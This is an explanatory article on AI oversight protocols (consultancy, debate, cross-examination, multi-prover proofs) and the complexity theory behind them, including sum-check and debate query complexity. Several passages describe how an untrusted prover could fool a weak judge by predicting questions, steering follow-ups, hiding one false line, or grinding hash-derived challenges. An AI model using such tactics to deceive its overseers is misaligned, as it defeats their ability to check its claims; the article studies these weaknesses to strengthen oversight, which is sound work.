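# How interaction rounds and prover isolation shape the power of AI oversight protocols

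## What provers, verifiers, rounds and isolation are

An AI oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a weak but trusted judge questions stronger, untrusted systems to decide whether a claim is true. The mathematics comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve or check them. Theorists worked out most of it in the 1980s, for cryptography and out of general curiosity. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, dates interactive proofs to about 1985, proofs with several provers to about 1988 and debates to about 1989. AI safety researchers adopted the theory because people, or weaker AI systems, may soon have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security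 Institute (AISI), lists what they hope to get from it: conditions under which a protocol rewards the right behaviour, proofs that some protocols cannot work, and bounds on error.

Suppose an AI system gives an engineer at an insurance company 60,000 lines of code for paying claims, which she could not have written herself. The specification includes a rule that the program must never pay the same claim twice. She has a day to accept or reject the code, which is not enough time to read it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses a case much like this one as its running example.

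She could hire one adviser, who has studied the whole program, to argue that it meets the specification and answer her questions. She could instead hire two who sit in the same room, and pay one only if she accepts the program and the other only if she rejects it. When the defender says that a database lock prevents double payment, the critic can reply that line 41,207 releases the lock too early, and she needs to read only the code around that line. Or she could put two advisers in separate rooms, ask one what a certain function does with a cancelled claim, and include the same question among a dozen others she asks the second. These two may both want her to accept a bad program, and they may have agreed on a story beforehand. But their story has to cover every question she might ask, and neither knows what the other has just said.

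### The parties and their errors

The engineer is the *verifier*, the weak but trusted party that asks the questions and gives the verdict. A verifier that is a person or a language model is usually called a judge. Each adviser is a *prover*, a strong but untrusted party that tries to convince the verifier. A *round* is one exchange in which each party has a chance to send a message. Papers count rounds differently. Hammond and Adam-Day count two rounds in a protocol where the prover sends one message and the verifier replies with its verdict, which is one round under the definition above.

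A useful protocol must be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that if the program meets its specification, some prover can get the verifier to accept that claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that if the program breaks its specification, the verifier rejects the claim with high probability, whatever the provers do. Because completeness only requires that some prover can succeed, a rejection doesn't disprove the claim. A lazy or hostile prover can make a poor case for a true claim.

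Kolli and Anand illustrate the role of chance with a Rubik's cube. Alice claims that a scrambled cube can be solved in at most *k* moves, and she shows the verifier a halfway position. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the moves from the scrambled cube to that position or the moves from that position to the solved cube. If Alice knows a solution, she passes every time. If no solution of at most *k* moves exists, at least one of the two halves is impossible whichever position she chose, so the verifier catches her at least half the time. Over ten repetitions, each with a fresh position and coin toss, her chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

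The standard definition requires less than this of a single run. The verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. These thresholds are a convention, because repetition reduces the error. If the verifier runs the protocol *k* times with fresh randomness and takes the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most $e^{-k/18}$, which falls below one in a million after 250 runs. This bound holds only if the errors come from that randomness. AISI warn that human biases are strongly correlated, both over time and between judges, and a judge with a fixed blind spot will make the same mistake in every run.

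Soundness has to be defined differently when the provers are opposed. An engineer who relies on a defender and a critic has no protection if the critic does nothing, so she can't be guaranteed to reject a bad program whatever *both* of them do. The guarantee is instead that the prover arguing for the truth has a strategy that wins with high probability against anything the other prover tries. This is weaker because it protects the engineer only if the honest prover finds that strategy and uses it.

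### What "power" means

The power of a protocol is the class of problems on which some verifier strategy is both complete and sound. A larger class means that the same weak verifier can check harder questions. The class also depends on which algorithms the prover and verifier may use. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that in the classical results the prover can be any algorithm, while the verifier must be a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and that other restrictions give other classes.

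"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as $n^3$. Complexity theorists phrase problems as yes-or-no questions, and six classes of them matter for oversight protocols:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether the determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix of whole numbers is zero.
- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, such as whether a social network contains *k* people who are all friends with one another (the list of names is the proof).
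- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as who wins a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, one trying to make it true and the other to make it false.
- **EXP** contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board with no limit on the number of moves.
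- **NEXP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time, such as whether anything satisfies a gigantic logical formula that a small circuit describes piece by piece.
- **RE** contains the problems for which some program confirms every "yes" eventually, with no limit on the wait, such as whether a given computer program ever halts.

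Each class contains the one before it. NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try every candidate proof for an NP problem in turn, wiping its memory between attempts. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats one.

Proving that the classes differ is much harder. Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem shows that RE is strictly larger than every other class on the list. The time hierarchy theorems, from the 1960s and 1970s, establish that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP. So at least one of the three steps between P and EXP must be strict, but as of December 2026 every individual step from P up to NEXP remains open.

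P ≠ NP was still unproven in December 2026, despite two major results on related conjectures. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which held that a standard NP problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP proof the year's most important result in his subject, but wrote on his blog, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still expected no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". In *I’ve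 been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97% before the October result, 95% after it, and 96% once VP ≠ VNP was proved.

Given enough rounds, a single prover can take a polynomial-time verifier up to PSPACE. Two opposed provers also reach PSPACE, and two isolated provers reach NEXP. Isolation therefore adds power only if PSPACE and NEXP differ, which is very likely but unproven. Fortnow, who helped prove the result for isolated provers, writes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

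### Isolation and opposition

The engineer's move from one adviser to two in a room, and then to two in different rooms, involved two separate changes, *isolation* and *opposition*. Isolation means that, while the protocol runs, no prover has access to the questions another receives or the answers it gives, though provers may agree on a strategy beforehand. Opposition means that the provers' goals conflict strictly, so one wins exactly when the other loses.

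Hammond and Adam-Day's formal framework separates isolation from opposition. They describe a protocol as a game in which agents send messages over channels, and each agent sees only the channels it belongs to. Each agent also has a loss function, a number it tries to minimize. Provers are isolated if no channel includes both of them and the verifier does not carry one prover's answers to the other. They are opposed if their loss functions are set so that whatever one gains, the other gives up. A designer can change the channels without changing the loss functions, and vice versa, so a protocol can have either property, both or neither.

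| | Shared goal, or only one prover | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|
| **No isolation** | Consultancy | Debate |
| **Isolation** | Multi-prover interactive proof | Double consultancy (with opposite answers); cross-examination |

*Consultancy* is the case where the engineer has a single adviser. It is "open" if the adviser chooses which answer to argue for and "assigned" if someone else chooses the answer, whether or not it is right. With only one prover, there is no other prover to isolate it from or to oppose it. Two advisers who share a goal and hear everything belong in the same cell as consultancy, because in theory one adviser could do anything they can do together.

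In *debate*, the provers oppose each other but are not isolated, because a critic has to hear an argument to find the flaw in it. In a multi-prover interactive proof, the provers cannot communicate with each other. This protocol assumes the worst about their motives, and the verifier's only check is to compare their answers. For checking code, Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the verifier could send parts of the program, or of the prover's answers, to a second, independent prover over a separate channel.

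Both designs in the last cell combine isolation with opposition, but they isolate different parties. In *double consultancy*, two advisers argue before the same judge without seeing each other's arguments, so the judge hears no rebuttals. The advisers are opponents if they must defend opposite answers and the judge can side with only one. (If both may argue for the same answer, the design belongs one cell to the left.) *Cross-examination* keeps the debate but sends the questions for one debater to separate copies of it, none of which sees what the others were asked. The copies share a goal, so they are isolated from each other but opposed only to the other debater. A debater who lies about one part of the program has to keep the lie consistent without knowing what its other copies have said.

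### What the theorems assume

The classical theorems assume ideal players. The prover has unlimited computing power, and in a debate the side defending the truth plays optimally. The verifier has limited computing power, but it follows its programme exactly, tosses fair coins and is never tired or swayed by charm. A tired engineer doesn't fit this description, and neither does a language model.

The guarantees also cover the worst case, meaning every input of every size, whereas machine learning usually aims for good average performance. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish the two for a verifier that learns from examples. Training that minimises the average error can yield a verifier that is right about most programs but that a prover can fool every time with certain faulty ones. Soundness requires a verifier that is hard to fool on any program, which is what training against the worst case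 aims to produce.

A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so the fact that debate reaches PSPACE implies nothing about whether a judge will be right 60% or 90% of the time on a stack of contracts. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a rather extreme example of the gap between growth and practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's parameters that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold an input large enough for it to do anything else. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers that engineers already use. He also notes, in the Computational Complexity post of 3 December, that P might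 equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to run.

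## Theorems on rounds with a single prover

With a single prover, the problems a verifier can check depend on the number of messages. One message from the prover gives NP. Any fixed number of messages from two upward gives the class AM, provided the verifier tosses coins. If the number of messages can grow with the size of the problem, the verifier can check any problem in PSPACE.

### Why extra rounds need random questions

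One message is an ordinary written proof, like the list of *k* mutual friends in a social network. (If the verifier may also toss coins while it reads, theorists call the class MA and expect it to equal NP.)

Extra rounds add no power if the prover can predict the verifier's questions. The prover can then write out the whole conversation and send it as a single message. The verifier only has to check that it would have asked those questions and would accept the answers.

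A 1986 protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson shows how a verifier can use secret randomness to check a prover's claim. Suppose the prover claims that two social networks of 50 people have different structures, meaning that no renaming of the people turns one into the other. The prover could show that the structures are the same by giving the renaming, but there is no equally obvious way to prove that they differ. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles the names, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the structures differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. After 20 repetitions, a cheating prover's chance of passing is about one in a million, and the prover has sent 20 bits in total.

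This protocol fails if the prover sees the coin. Yet Goldwasser and Sipser proved, also in 1986, that the verifier can always avoid keeping secrets by adding two messages. For the two networks, the version without secrets relies on counting. A list of every possible renaming of both networks has twice as many distinct entries when their structures differ as when they are the same (symmetrical networks need a small correction). The verifier publicly announces a random condition that only a small share of all networks meet, and asks the prover for an entry on the list that meets it. A prover with the longer list succeeds about twice as often, and repeating the test makes the difference clear.

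### Why a constant number of rounds adds little

AM is the class of problems that can be decided with two messages, in which the verifier sends its coin tosses and the prover replies. Babai and Moran showed in the 1980s that allowing any larger constant number of messages gives the same class.

Their idea is to let the verifier go first. Take a protocol with three messages: the prover sends 20 bits, the verifier sends coin tosses, and the prover answers. To save a message, the verifier could send its coin tosses at the start and let the prover send everything else at once. But a cheating prover would then see the coins before choosing its 20 bits. It has only $2^{20}$ choices, about a million. If the verifier sends some 275 sets of coins instead of one and takes the majority verdict, the chance that any particular choice lets the prover cheat successfully falls below one in four million.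 Summing over all the choices, the chance that even one of them works is at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, the prover cannot cheat successfully even though it has seen the coins.

Each swap of this kind lengthens the remaining messages and, in the worst case, roughly squares the length of the conversation. After ten swaps the length is still polynomial, though the exponent can be about a thousand. If the number of swaps grows with the problem size, the length is no longer polynomial, so the method can't collapse a protocol with polynomially many rounds.

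Complexity theorists don't expect AM to contain coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A typical coNP claim is that no assignment of values satisfies a given formula. Their reason involves the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes defined by questions of the form "is there an *x* such that for every *y* ...?", with one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" at each level. NP and coNP make up the first level. According to *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026), AM lies within the half of the second level whose questions begin with "for every".

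If AM contained coNP, a prover could handle any question on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that begins with "is there an *x*" by sending *x* and running the two-message protocol for the remaining coNP claim. This three-message protocol can be reduced to two messages. Every "there is" question on the second level would therefore also be a "for every" question, and all the higher levels would collapse to the second. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos published this argument in 1987. Nobody has ruled out such a collapse, but most theorists would be astonished by it.

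### Polynomially many rounds

In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan gave the *sum-check* protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of how many assignments satisfy a formula. If the number is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, so the protocol can handle every problem in coNP, which protocols with a constant number of rounds probably cannot do.

The formula ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND $x_3$ is satisfied by three of the eight possible assignments, because $x_3$ must be true and so must at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose the prover claims that the number is 4.

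The verifier first turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. AND becomes multiplication, and *a* OR *b* becomes $a + b - ab$. The result is

$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)\,x_3,$$

which has the same value as the formula whenever the variables are 0 or 1. But *p* also has values at inputs such as $x_1 = 37$, which mean nothing in logic, and the protocol depends on them. All the arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100. The count is the sum of *p* over the eight assignments of 0s and 1s.

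In the first round, the verifier asks for that sum as a polynomial in $X$, with $x_1$ left open. The true answer is $X + 1$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so a prover that has claimed 4 can't send it. Suppose it sends $2X + 1$ instead, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The verifier checks the addition, draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and fixes $x_1 = 37$. The prover's polynomial equals 75 there, so the prover is now committed to the claim that the remaining sum, over $x_2$ and $x_3$, is 75, when it is really 38. The second round handles $x_2$ in the same way, and the third handles $x_3$.

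| Round | Required total at 0 and 1 | Line the prover sends | True line | Random number | Value the prover is committed to | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $2X + 1$ | $X + 1$ | 37 | 75 | 38 |
| 2 | 75 | $X + 37$ | $37 - 36X$ | 20 | 57 | 24 |
| 3 | 57 | $57X$ | $24X$ | 60 | 87 | 26 |

Once every variable has a value, the verifier can do the last step without help. It computes $p(37, 20, 60)$, gets 26 instead of the 87 the prover is committed to, and rejects.

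The prover can succeed with a false claim only if one of the random numbers turns it into a true one. In each round, the prover has to send a line that differs from the true one, because the two must have different totals at 0 and 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible random numbers makes the claim true. Over three rounds, the prover's chance of success is at most 3/101, just under 3%, and a larger prime makes it as small as the verifier wants. With 100 variables, counting directly would require checking about $10^{30}$ assignments, while sum-check takes 100 rounds and a single evaluation of *p*.

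The order of the messages is essential. Suppose the prover knew before the first round that the verifier would choose 37. It could then send $84X + 61$. This line passes the check because its values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 44, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 37 its value is 38, which is the correct value, so the prover can answer honestly from there and the verifier accepts the false count with certainty. Leaking one number early is enough to break the protocol, but the verifier can safely reveal each number once the prover has sent the line for that round.

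Shamir soon extended the method to all of PSPACE, where a typical problem is to decide whether a formula with alternating quantifiers ("there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ ...") is true. "For every" multiplies the values at 0 and 1, while "there is" combines them as OR does. Both can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 40 quantifiers the prover might have to send a trillion coefficients. Shen's simplification adds rounds that bring the degree back down without changing the values at 0 and 1. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) sets out a version in which no polynomial has degree above two. In a number system with *q* elements, the verifier's random choice then rescues a lying prover with probability at most $2/q$ per round. Over *T* rounds with $q = 8(T+1)$, the total probability is below 1/4.

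PSPACE is also the upper bound for protocols with one prover. A computer with polynomial memory can search the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and choosing the prover's best replies, to determine whether any prover could succeed.

In the classical protocol, the honest prover may have to add up exponentially many terms. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work to a polynomial in the running time of the computation being proved, for computations that use polynomial memory and take up to $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

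### When the verifier can save rounds

If the prover's computing power is limited, cryptography can replace most of the interaction. In Kilian's 1992 protocol, the prover writes a very long proof in a format that spreads any error over many places. It uses a hash function to compute a short fingerprint of the proof and sends this to the verifier, which then asks to see a few random positions. To alter the proof after hearing the question, the prover would need to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Theorists call such protocols *arguments*, because an unlimited prover could cheat. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives single-prover protocols for computations that consult an outside source. Its protocols that are secure against unlimited provers need more rounds as the computation gets deeper (has a longer chain of dependent steps), while one that is secure only against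 polynomial-time provers needs a constant number of rounds.

With Fiat and Shamir's 1986 method, the verifier doesn't need to ask questions, because the prover computes each challenge itself by applying a public hash function to its own messages so far. The prover still has to choose a line before it learns the challenge, but it can try one line after another in private. With arithmetic modulo 101, a prover who tries every permitted line in the first round has about a 63% chance of finding one that lets a false claim pass. Practical systems therefore use very large primes. They also rely on the prover being unable to break the hash function, and I would not take that for granted when the prover is a powerful AI system.

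In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (25 November 2026), Aaronson predicted that algorithms found by AI will break some cryptosystems now in use, though he wasn't sure which.

Quantum messages reduce the number of rounds needed, even when the prover has unlimited computing power. John Watrous's *PSPACE has 2-round quantum interactive proof systems* (1999) showed that three messages are enough for all of PSPACE. *Two-message quantum interactive proofs are in PSPACE* (Jain, Upadhyay and Watrous, 2009) showed that two messages can't go beyond PSPACE. Whether two messages are enough for all of PSPACE remained open until November 2026, when Liu proved that they are, so QIP(2) = PSPACE. Aaronson wrote that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the top complexity results of the year. Liu used language models at every stage of the work.

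Liu's verifier prepares pairs of entangled particles, keeps one of each pair and sends the other to the prover. The proof turns sum-check into a loop by linking the last claim back to the opening claim that the formula is true. To pass, the prover must supply a mixture of claims that one step around the loop turns into a uniform distribution over all possible claims. The prover can do this if the formula is true. If it is false, the result always differs from uniform by at least $1/(32(T+1)^2)$, where *T* is again the number of sum-check rounds, and the verifier can detect a gap of that size by running many copies in parallel. A judge who exchanges ordinary text with an AI system cannot reduce the number of rounds in this way unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

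### When the verifier cannot save rounds

The collapse to two messages increases the verifier's work polynomially, which matters a lot if the verifier doesn't have time to read its whole input, like the engineer with 60,000 lines of code and one day. Theorists model this situation with *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the input. It can't reliably notice a single wrong character that way, so the definition only requires it to reject inputs that differ from every valid one in a sizeable fraction of positions.

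For these verifiers, Gur and Rothblum proved in 2017 that extra rounds keep adding power. They constructed a single problem for which, for every constant *r*, a protocol with about $r^2$ rounds lets the verifier finish in some time *t*, a small power of the input length, whereas any protocol with *r* rounds takes at least $t^{100}$. The proof needs no unproven conjecture, unlike the case for believing that AM is smaller than PSPACE. Extra rounds can therefore help a verifier with little time far more than the constant-round collapse suggests. This gives the engineer only limited reassurance, because the definition lets the verifier accept a program that is very close to a correct one, such as a program with one bad line out of 60,000.

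### Consultancy as a single-prover proof

Consultancy has the form of a single-prover proof, with each question and its answer making up one round. Soundness must hold against every prover strategy, including that of a consultant told to defend a false answer, so it covers both open and assigned consultancy.

The theorems carry over only in part. If the consultant can predict the judge's questions, a long dialogue gives the judge nothing that a single essay couldn't. This could easily happen when the judge is a language model that runs without randomness on a prompt the consultant can guess. Unpredictable questions aren't enough on their own. In sum-check, a false count forces the prover to send a line that is wrong at 100 or more of its 101 points, so one random question per round nearly always keeps the claim false until the verifier can check it directly. Free text and human judgments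 lack this algebraic structure. A consultant defending the claims program may need to lie about only one of its 60,000 lines of code and can tell the truth about the rest. A judge who picked lines at random with replacement, and read each one perfectly, would need about 180,000 picks for a 95% chance of finding that line.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what a dialogue would need in order to carry a guarantee anyway. The claim must have a definite truth value and stay fixed throughout, so a revised answer starts a new review. The judge begins with an evidence value of 1 and rejects as soon as a check fails. Each passed check multiplies the value by $1/\bar{q}$, where

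$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

Here *q* is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* is a lower bound on the chance that the judge performs the check correctly. She accepts when the value reaches $1/\delta$ and rejects if she runs out of rounds first. A false claim passes with probability at most $\bar{q}$, and the reward for passing is $1/\bar{q}$, so the value can't grow on average. The judge therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$.

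The bounds are hard to establish because they must hold after every possible dialogue and against every strategy, including one where the consultant gives accurate answers in a form that is confusing to check. An average success rate across judges or tasks does not establish them, and neither does a test against a few scripted liars, such as the two in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. A true claim has a guaranteed chance of acceptance only if the consultant also answers adequately with some known probability. The guarantee equals that probability multiplied by *c* once for every round, so each additional check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

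Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to a conference schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule has a conflict, a random check lands on a violated requirement with probability at least 1/100. With $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the judge needs 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less effort and, if she made no mistakes, would show whether the schedule has a conflict.

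Follow-up questions let the consultant steer the judge away from the conflict, because she naturally asks about whatever the last answer brought up. The 1/100 chance of exposing the conflict then no longer holds. The judge can fix this by reserving a fixed share of rounds, chosen at random, for checks drawn from the complete list. She must write the list before the dialogue starts, and the consultant must not be able to tell a reserved check from a follow-up. In the other rounds, she can ask what she likes. A passed check counts as the same amount of evidence in either kind of round, but that amount is smaller than before, because only the reserved checks have a known chance of exposing a conflict. With one round in five reserved on average, the judge needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332. At 90% reliability per check, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is about $10^{-76}$.

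Algebra can make each check much more likely to catch an error. To check a claimed matrix product $AB = C$, the judge picks a random vector *t* of 0s and 1s and compares $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$. If the product is wrong anywhere, the two differ for at least half of all such vectors, so *q* is 1/2 instead of 99/100. In an example with 20 × 20 matrices and assumed figures for human reliability, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3% and accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of structure to replace the human judge with a fixed verification algorithm. They trained a small network to compute greatest common divisors and prove each answer to the algorithm. The best version's proofs passed 96% of the time, and the algorithm's soundness holds for any prover, however it was trained.

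Most questions people would want to ask a consultant fit these theorems less well. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments and matters of preference, which have no agreed truth value. They also exclude statements about how a program behaves on every input, such as the engineer's rule that the program must never pay the same claim twice. Even for statements that qualify, the theorems take *q* and *c* as given and don't show how to obtain them from free-form conversation.

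## Theorems on debate between two opposed provers

An opponent makes it much easier to check a statement about every input, such as the engineer's rule that the program must never pay the same claim twice. If the program breaks the rule, the opponent can name a sequence of claims that makes it pay one of them twice, and the engineer only has to run the program on that sequence. If the opponent can't name one, the engineer accepts. This takes one message, provided the sequence is short enough to run. With a single prover, probably no fixed number of messages is enough for statements of this kind, because they belong to coNP.

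In longer debates the provers answer each other, and with polynomially many messages such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) recounts that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had proved this about abstract games by 1981. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) recasts the players as AI systems and the verifier as a person. Papers on debate often call the verifier a judge, even when it is an algorithm.

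### A quantified formula as a debate

Here is a typical PSPACE problem, a formula with four alternating quantifiers that may be true or false:

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3\, \forall x_4:\ (x_1 \lor x_4) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4)$$

The formula is true exactly when there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$ such that for every $x_4$ all three brackets are true. Alice argues that it is true and Bob argues that it is false. They set the variables in the order written, and each sees all the earlier choices. Alice chooses the "there is" variables, $x_1$ and $x_3$, and Bob chooses the "for every" variables, $x_2$ and $x_4$. The judge then puts the four values into the brackets. Alice wins if all three brackets are true, and otherwise Bob wins.

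Alice can always win this game. She sets $x_1$ to true, which makes the first bracket true. After Bob chooses $x_2$, she sets $x_3$ to the opposite value, which makes the other two brackets true whatever Bob chooses for $x_4$. If she makes a mistake, Bob can win. If she sets $x_1$ to false, he sets $x_4$ to false, which makes the first bracket false. If she sets $x_3$ to the same value as $x_2$, then either both are false and so is the second bracket, or both are true and Bob makes the third bracket false by setting $x_4$ to true.

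Alice can force a win when she has a first move such that, for every reply, she has a second move, and so on. The formula expresses this same condition, so Alice can force a win if it is true, and Bob can if it is false. The judge checks only one of the 16 possible games. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ possible games, but the judge still reads only 100 values and evaluates the formula once.

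A polynomial-time procedure can turn any PSPACE problem into a quantified Boolean formula, so debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. It can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because the polynomial-space search that gives the upper bound for a single prover also works on the tree of possible debates.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her count, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob points to the second half. Alice splits that into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 12 to 15, which contains only 13. After two more splits, she is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge checks that single number. For primes below $2^{100}$, the debate takes 100 splits, and the judge still checks only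 one number.

Sum-check also exposes a false count, but it relies on random numbers and polynomials to carry the error from one round to the next. If the judge picked a half at random at each split, the chance of following a lie through 100 splits would be about $10^{-30}$. Bob knows which half is wrong, so the judge needs no randomness or polynomials. The last step can be any question the judge can answer, so debate suits ordinary language much better than sum-check does.

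Halving also works for long computations. For a deterministic program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps, Alice states the contents of its memory at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They then split that half the same way, and after 100 splits they disagree about only one step. The memory has to be small enough for Alice to write down.

### What each further move adds

Irving and colleagues count single moves, so two of their moves make one round. When Alice goes first, a debate with a fixed number *n* of moves decides exactly the problems on level *n* of the polynomial hierarchy in which the first quantifier is "there exists".

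| Messages | Single prover | Debate, Alice first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NP | NP (level 1) |
| 2 | AM | Level 2 |
| 3 | AM | Level 3 |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Theorists believe that every further move in a debate lets the judge decide new problems, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an extra move ever stopped adding power. With a single prover, by contrast, the third message adds no power.

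The reason is that Bob fits his reply to what Alice has just said. With a single prover, the verifier replies with a set of coin tosses, and it can safely send a few hundred sets in advance instead. But perhaps only one in a million of Bob's possible replies refutes Alice's claim, and a different claim would need a different reply. If Bob had to speak first, he generally couldn't cover all her possible claims with a short list. The four-variable formula shows how much the order can matter. If Alice had to choose $x_3$ before Bob chose $x_2$, Bob would copy her choice and win, so the formula would be false.

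The advantage of having an opponent shows up in short debates but disappears over polynomially many moves, at least in terms of complexity classes. Papadimitriou replaced Bob with a player who tosses coins, and Feigenbaum reports that such games still decide exactly PSPACE. In short debates, because AM lies in the "for every" half of the second level, two moves with Bob going first are enough to cover everything a single prover can establish in any fixed number of messages. For a human judge with patience for only a few exchanges, this probably matters more than the fact that both kinds of protocol reach PSPACE over many moves.

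### How much the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of it the judge needs to read. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function *f* of *n* input bits, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest number $\ell$ for which some debate lets the judge decide *f* by reading at most $\ell$ bits of the input and transcript combined. The debater who is right must be able to force the correct verdict. The judge is deterministic but can choose each position to read based on the bits already read. Both debaters know the input and can write as much as they like.

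Their main tool is the *single-step check*. Suppose a circuit computes *f*, meaning a network of gates that each work out one bit from two others. Then

$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2(\text{number of gates}) + 3.$$

Alice argues that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob argues that it outputs 1. Alice writes down a value for every gate, and Bob names one gate. The judge reads the gate's name, then the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice gave it a 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

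If the output is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no gate he can name to win. If the output is 1 and Alice writes a 1 at the output gate, Bob names that gate and wins. If she writes a 0 there instead, at least one of her values is false. Bob goes through the gates in the order the circuit computes them and names the first one with a false value. Both inputs to that gate are correct, so the false value can't follow from them.

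For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 bits and the judge reads 23, of which 20 identify the gate Bob has named and 3 give the values of its two inputs and its output. This count excludes the work of looking up the gate's type and which wires lead into it, which is easy if the circuit has a regular layout.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method for shallow circuits in which Alice doesn't have to write out the computation. The debaters trace a path from the output to an input. At an AND gate, Alice picks an input wire that she says carries a 0. At an OR gate, Bob picks one that he says carries a 1. The judge reads every move and the input bit at the end of the path, so the number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus one. For a balanced tree of depth 20, the debaters make only 20 moves and the judge reads 21 bits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of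 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the single-step check.

The debaters can also apply the single-step check to the judge's work. After a debate about a quantified formula, the judge would normally read every move and evaluate the formula. Instead, Alice writes out that evaluation and Bob points to one gate in it for the judge to check. If the evaluation takes a circuit of $n^3$ gates, the judge reads about $3\log_2 n + 3$ bits. Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge reads $O(\log n)$ bits.

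The functions with this property form exactly the class PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the judge may use a helper string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. The helper string is needed because each input length has its own circuit, and the circuits for different lengths need not be related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads $\ell$ bits never needs more than $2^\ell$ rounds, and use this to show that $O(\log n)$ bits can't take the judge beyond PSPACE/poly. The first position the judge reads is fixed. The second depends on the bit at the first, so there are two candidates for it, then four for the third, and so on. There are therefore fewer than $2^\ell$ positions that the judge could ever read, and the debaters can drop any round that contains none of them.

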